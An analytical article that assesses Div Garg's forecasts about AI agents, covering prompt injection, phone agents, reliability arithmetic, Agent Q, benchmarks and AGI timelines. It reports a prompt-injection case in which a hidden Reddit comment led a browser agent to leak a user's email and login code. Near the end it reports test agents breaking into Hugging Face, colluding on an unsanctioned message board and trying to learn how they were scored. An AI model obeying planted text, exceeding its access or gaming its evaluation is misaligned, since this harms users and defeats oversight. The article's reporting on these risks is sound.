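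MultiOn's main defense in 2023 was to check each command before running it. This can stop an agent from executing malicious code, but many harmful actions consist of commands that look safe individually. For example, an agent that types an email address into a text field may be filling in a checkout form, or it may be posting the address in a public comment.

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated almost exactly this against Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. The agent looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's inbox and posted both as a reply.

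Defenses have improved since then. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded in its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk. If each poisoned page had an independent 1% chance of taking over an agent, an agent that read 100 of them would be taken over at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The following month OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

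The practical remedy is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Garg had MultiOn block banking sites in 2023, and in 2026 he still gave a banking app as an example of something people probably shouldn't let an agent use. He told Ascend that trust is a ladder. People will start by giving an agent their calendar, then let it buy things, and finally let it manage their money. That is a sensible account of how users gain confidence, but an attacker can wait until the agent is managing their money. Garg identified the risk of deceived agents early and correctly, and it remains one of the best reasons to doubt that people will soon let agents take over everything they do on a computer.

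### Talking to the phone

Garg now hopes to show on the phone that agents are the next way of using computers. In January 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted MultiOn to be what Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could never be. A user would ask for a burger and it would arrive, without the user opening a laptop. The agent would run on MultiOn's servers.

Early in 2024 Garg argued that local models were the only way to serve a billion users, because his company could not afford the computing power to run an agent for each of them. A year later he forecast fast models that would run on the user's device. AGI, Inc. has since built small models for phones and PCs, so the forecast has held for his own product. Other companies have also put small models on phones, but mostly for tasks like summarizing text, and the leading agents still depend on data centers.

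Garg told Ascend that a local agent is also more private because screenshots and passwords need not leave the phone, and that users could trust it with their credit cards. Local processing protects that data from a leak at the AI company but not from prompt injection, because an agent that reads a malicious email on the phone can still send passwords out through the phone's apps.

Phone agents have met the same resistance as web agents. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a test phone in China whose Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps by looking at the screen and tapping. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out, and other large apps also restricted the assistant. ByteDance then disabled it in banking apps and some games. Google took a cooperative approach, announcing in February 2026 that Gemini would order rides and food on some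 new Samsung and Pixel phones, at first in only a small number of chosen apps. Garg's claim that an agent which can tap and type can use any app is technically plausible, but a phone agent still needs the app's owner to tolerate it.

AGI, Inc. points to benchmarks as evidence that its agent works. Metacast, describing Garg's March 2026 interview, says the company is "topping" AndroidWorld, a test Google researchers published in 2024. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as adding a contact or recording an expense, and software checks the phone's state afterwards to see whether the agent succeeded. Developers report their own scores to its leaderboard, using different models and methods. Minitap, another start-up, had reported completing all 116 tasks by February 2026, so AGI, Inc. could at best have tied for first when the interview came out.

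The scores do support part of the interface thesis. In the original tests, people completed about 80% of the tasks and the best agent about 31%. Within two years, agents had overtaken people on this kind of chore. But AndroidWorld measures accuracy, not speed. Most of its apps are simple and need no account, and its tasks don't include purchases such as ordering a burger.

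## From agents to AGI

Early in 2025, Garg told Cerebral Valley that AGI was likely within three years, "maybe even sooner". He called three years his conservative estimate, so the forecast is for early 2028 at the latest. By AGI he meant an assistant that is an expert in many subjects and can do things for its user "with close to 99% accuracy".

### What the action requirement adds

Garg's definition of AGI requires more than knowledge, so it excludes a chatbot that can explain every airline's baggage rules but books the wrong flight. If knowledge were enough, he might have said that AGI had already arrived. That spring, he told his Stanford students that AI already seemed to have "some sort of superintelligence" in chat and reasoning, compared with average people. His definition is unusual mainly because it includes a number. OpenAI's charter also requires more than knowledge, since it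 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The difficulty of reaching Garg's 99% depends heavily on which tasks are counted, since people score well below that on some standard tests. *WebArena* (2023) tests agents on working copies of several kinds of website. People completed 78% of its tasks, and the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%. An agent could therefore use websites better than most people and still not be AGI by Garg's definition.

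He also didn't say what should judge success. His company's benchmark, REAL, uses software to check whether an action left the website in the right state and a language model to grade answers to questions. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, relied on the language model because it was more accurate than the software check. Even a judge that is wrong only 2% of the time makes it hard to tell an agent that succeeds 97% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time.

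Garg has set stricter standards elsewhere. In *Everyday AGI*, he wrote that an agent should be as dependable as the apps people already use. At Stanford, he said agents need to be close to 99.9% reliable before people give them access to payments and bank details. By his figures, a system could qualify as AGI and still fail ten times too often for people to trust it with a bank account.

### How small errors add up

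As in the forty-step grocery order, if each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. In January 2024 Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that MultiOn's agent needed fewer than 20 steps for a simple task and perhaps 100 for a research task.

| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
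| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% |

To reach 99% on whole tasks, an agent needs about 99.95% per step for a 20-step task and 99.99% for a 100-step one.

These figures assume that a single mistake ruins the task, which is too pessimistic. An agent that picks the wrong date can often notice and change it. If an agent makes a mistake at one step in 100 but repairs 19 out of 20 of them, only one step in 2,000 does lasting damage, and a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time. This works only for mistakes the agent can see and undo. Garg also warned the students that an agent can get stuck in a loop, repeating the same failed action and wasting money on computing.

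Letting an agent retry a task helps less than one might expect. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) gave agents five attempts at each task in REAL. On average across several models, they succeeded at least once on 54% of the tasks, or 56% with a memory of procedures that had worked before. An agent with only a 20% chance of success on each attempt at every task would reach 67% if its five attempts were independent. The agents must have been failing some of the same tasks repeatedly.

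Garg told Cerebral Valley that going from 95% to 99% is the "most expensive and time-consuming part", and that each further decimal place is harder. This is plausible, because going from 95% to 99% means eliminating four out of every five remaining failures, and developers have usually fixed the common ones by then. Rare failures are also hard to find. The REAL benchmark has 112 tasks, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about one of them, and a single run could hardly distinguish it from a 97% agent.

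### Agent Q

In January 2024, Garg said agents should learn a new website as people do, by trying things, failing and remembering what worked. He thought this could take them from 90% or 95% to nearly 100%. MultiOn tested the idea that summer with two Stanford researchers. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), which Garg co-wrote, reported the results.

Agent Q treats a website as a tree, with pages as branching points and actions as branches. At each page, a language model proposes several actions, such as opening the date menu or searching for a restaurant. A critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, ranks them by how useful they look. The system then explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped DeepMind's AlphaGo play Go. It picks the action with the highest value of

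Q + c·√(ln N / (1 + N′))

where Q is the action's estimated chance of success, N is the number of visits to the current page, N′ is the number of visits to the page the action leads to, and c is a constant. The first term favors actions that have worked, and the second favors those the agent has rarely tried. Each attempt ends with a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure, which the system uses to update Q for every action along the way.

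The last stage is training. The system uses the search results and the critic's ranking together to pair a better action with a worse one from the same page. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to make the better action more likely and the worse one less likely. This lets the agent learn from its failures, which ordinary training on good examples doesn't use.

The main test was booking tables on the live OpenTable website. GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots, counted a booking as successful if the date, time, party size and customer details were right and the agent clicked to complete the reservation. Llama 3 70B, the open model the team started from, succeeded 18.6% of the time. Training on 600 successful attempts raised this to 67.2%, above the 62.6% for GPT-4o without such training. The full Agent Q training raised it to 81.7%, and letting the trained agent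 search during the booking raised it to 95.4%.

Garg told the Stanford students that the agent went from 18.6% to 95.4% in less than a day of training. But Putta and colleagues credit a day of data collection only with the rise to 81.7%, and the further rise to 95.4% to search. An agent that searches may try one route, back out and try another, which is fine when choosing a date from a menu but dangerous when making a payment. Putta and colleagues warned that the agent's mistakes might be hard to reverse in email, payments and official filings, and that this limits where anyone can safely use it.

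The bookings took 13.9 steps on average. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the original model would have got about 89% of them right, even though it failed more than four bookings in five. The per-step rate would be 98.6% after training and 99.7% with search.

Agent Q shows little about the rest of the web, because the team trained and tested it on the same site, with requests that varied mainly in the restaurant, time and customer. On WebShop, a simulated store, the same method with a weaker model reached 50.5%, against 50.0% for the average person, a difference too small to mean much on 1,087 test tasks. In November 2024 Labenz asked Garg on The Cognitive Revolution why agents could beat people on benchmarks but not in real life. Garg answered that a benchmark covers a narrow domain, and that his team could train on each site in it but not on every site on the internet.

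### Scores on many sites

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) tried to test agents more broadly by building copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn, and writing 112 everyday tasks for them. Copies make a fairer test because they stay the same. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, also uses simulated sites because product listings and review counts on live sites change too often to check answers reliably. In April 2025, the best model on REAL, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks, while GPT-4o completed 14%.

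Garg told Cerebral Valley that an agent that can do a task on the copies should be able to do it on the real sites. This is too optimistic, since real sites change without notice and may try to block bots. But failure on the copies is good evidence that an agent isn't ready.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a table of results on an expanded set of 233 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first with 74.7%. But the models attempted different tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice, with scores of 41% and 72%. The highest score that appears to come from a full run of the original 112 tasks is about 60%, by an agent called GBOX.

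OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, gives a clearer picture of progress. When it came out, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. Agents had caught up with people in two years but were still far from 99%. They may never reach 99% on this test, because about a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, according to a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

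### Search and reinforcement learning

In January 2024 Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that combining language models with planning methods such as Monte Carlo tree search might lead to a lot of progress that year. This forecast held. In July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with search and reinforcement learning, helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Agent Q followed in August.

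The bigger advance of 2024, however, was OpenAI's o1, released in September, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length in text before it answers. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, works similarly. Its developers reported that they had tried Monte Carlo tree search but struggled to make it work at scale. Tree search has remained useful for web agents. *WebOperator* (2025), which takes care to backtrack safely, reached 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o, compared with 37.2% for an earlier tree-search agent using the same model.

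Garg expected reinforcement learning to help agents much more than language models. He was right that it would help agents, and Agent Q is an early example, but he underestimated how much it would help language models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, while o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, solved 74%. The forecast was doubtful even for ordinary chat when he made it, because ChatGPT had depended on reinforcement learning from human ratings since 2022.

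He also overestimated how capable a model must be before reinforcement learning can improve it. He said the model had to succeed perhaps 90% of the time already, but DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to raise a base model's score on the same exam from about 16% to 71%.

Garg later credited DeepSeek with the "fundamental breakthrough", but OpenAI had shown four months before DeepSeek that the method worked with language models. DeepSeek did explain much more about how to do it. In November 2024 Garg had described o1 as very good at mathematics but not at much else, a view he revised within months.

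### Agents that build agents

A member of the Stanford audience asked Garg in spring 2025 whether people would automate the creation of AI agents, making many specialized ones obsolete. He said this was "going to happen" and was probably already happening in the bigger labs. He mentioned OpenAI's research agents and Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose agents write research papers and train models.

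The best evidence comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

Garg's forecast that agents would help build other agents has therefore proved correct. His remark that this was already happening in 2025 was true only in a weaker sense, because agents then wrote code and ran experiments for researchers who led nearly all the work. He gave no date for agents taking over the whole process, so that part of the forecast is too vague to score.

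### The AGI forecast in December 2026

The AGI forecast is not yet due, but the knowledge half of Garg's definition already looks easy to meet. In the 2025 lecture he wondered whether models might reach the level of a mathematics PhD. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

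This is much stronger evidence about knowledge and reasoning than about reliable action. Wrong turns in the search for a proof do little harm, because the search has to succeed only once and the checker rejects faulty steps before anyone relies on them. An assistant that books flights has to succeed nearly every time, since the airline charges for mistakes.

Agents also still exceed their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Garg had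 described the general problem in November 2024, when he said that a reinforcement-learning system may find a way to cheat on whatever score developers choose.

The break-in shows a gap in the definition, though it is no sign that agents are too weak to be AGI. A judge that looks only at the result could count a task as a success even if the agent broke into another company's computers to complete it. Garg plainly wants to rule out such behavior, since he told the students that nobody wants an agent to "go rogue", but a 99% success rate doesn't measure whether an agent has done so.

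Whether the forecast comes true will depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Agents could well reach 99% by early 2028 on short, familiar errands where a person approves anything irreversible. Long tasks on unfamiliar websites are a much harder test. OSWorld scores have risen fast enough that it would be rash to rule out 99% on those tasks too, but agents would have to complete what Garg considers the most expensive part of the work in little more than a year.

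### Accidents and two camps

In January 2024, Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that something might go wrong "in a very big way" as people started using agents maliciously, for instance to build an AI virus. He gave no date and called it only a possibility, so the forecast is too vague to score.

Some of what he feared has happened. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of OpenAI's own agents, not with a malicious user. Garg had expected a big incident to make reputation matter more, with websites admitting agents from companies they trusted. But the break-in shows that agents from a well-known company can also misbehave.

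In the same interview, he predicted that opinion about AI might split into two camps well beyond the technology world. One would see AI as the best thing for humanity, and the other, in his caricature, would want nuclear strikes on data centers. He gave no deadline for this forecast either.

Politics has moved partly in that direction. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. People who build or invest in AI are funding both sides, which isn't the division Garg described. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and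 most of the others felt both equally.
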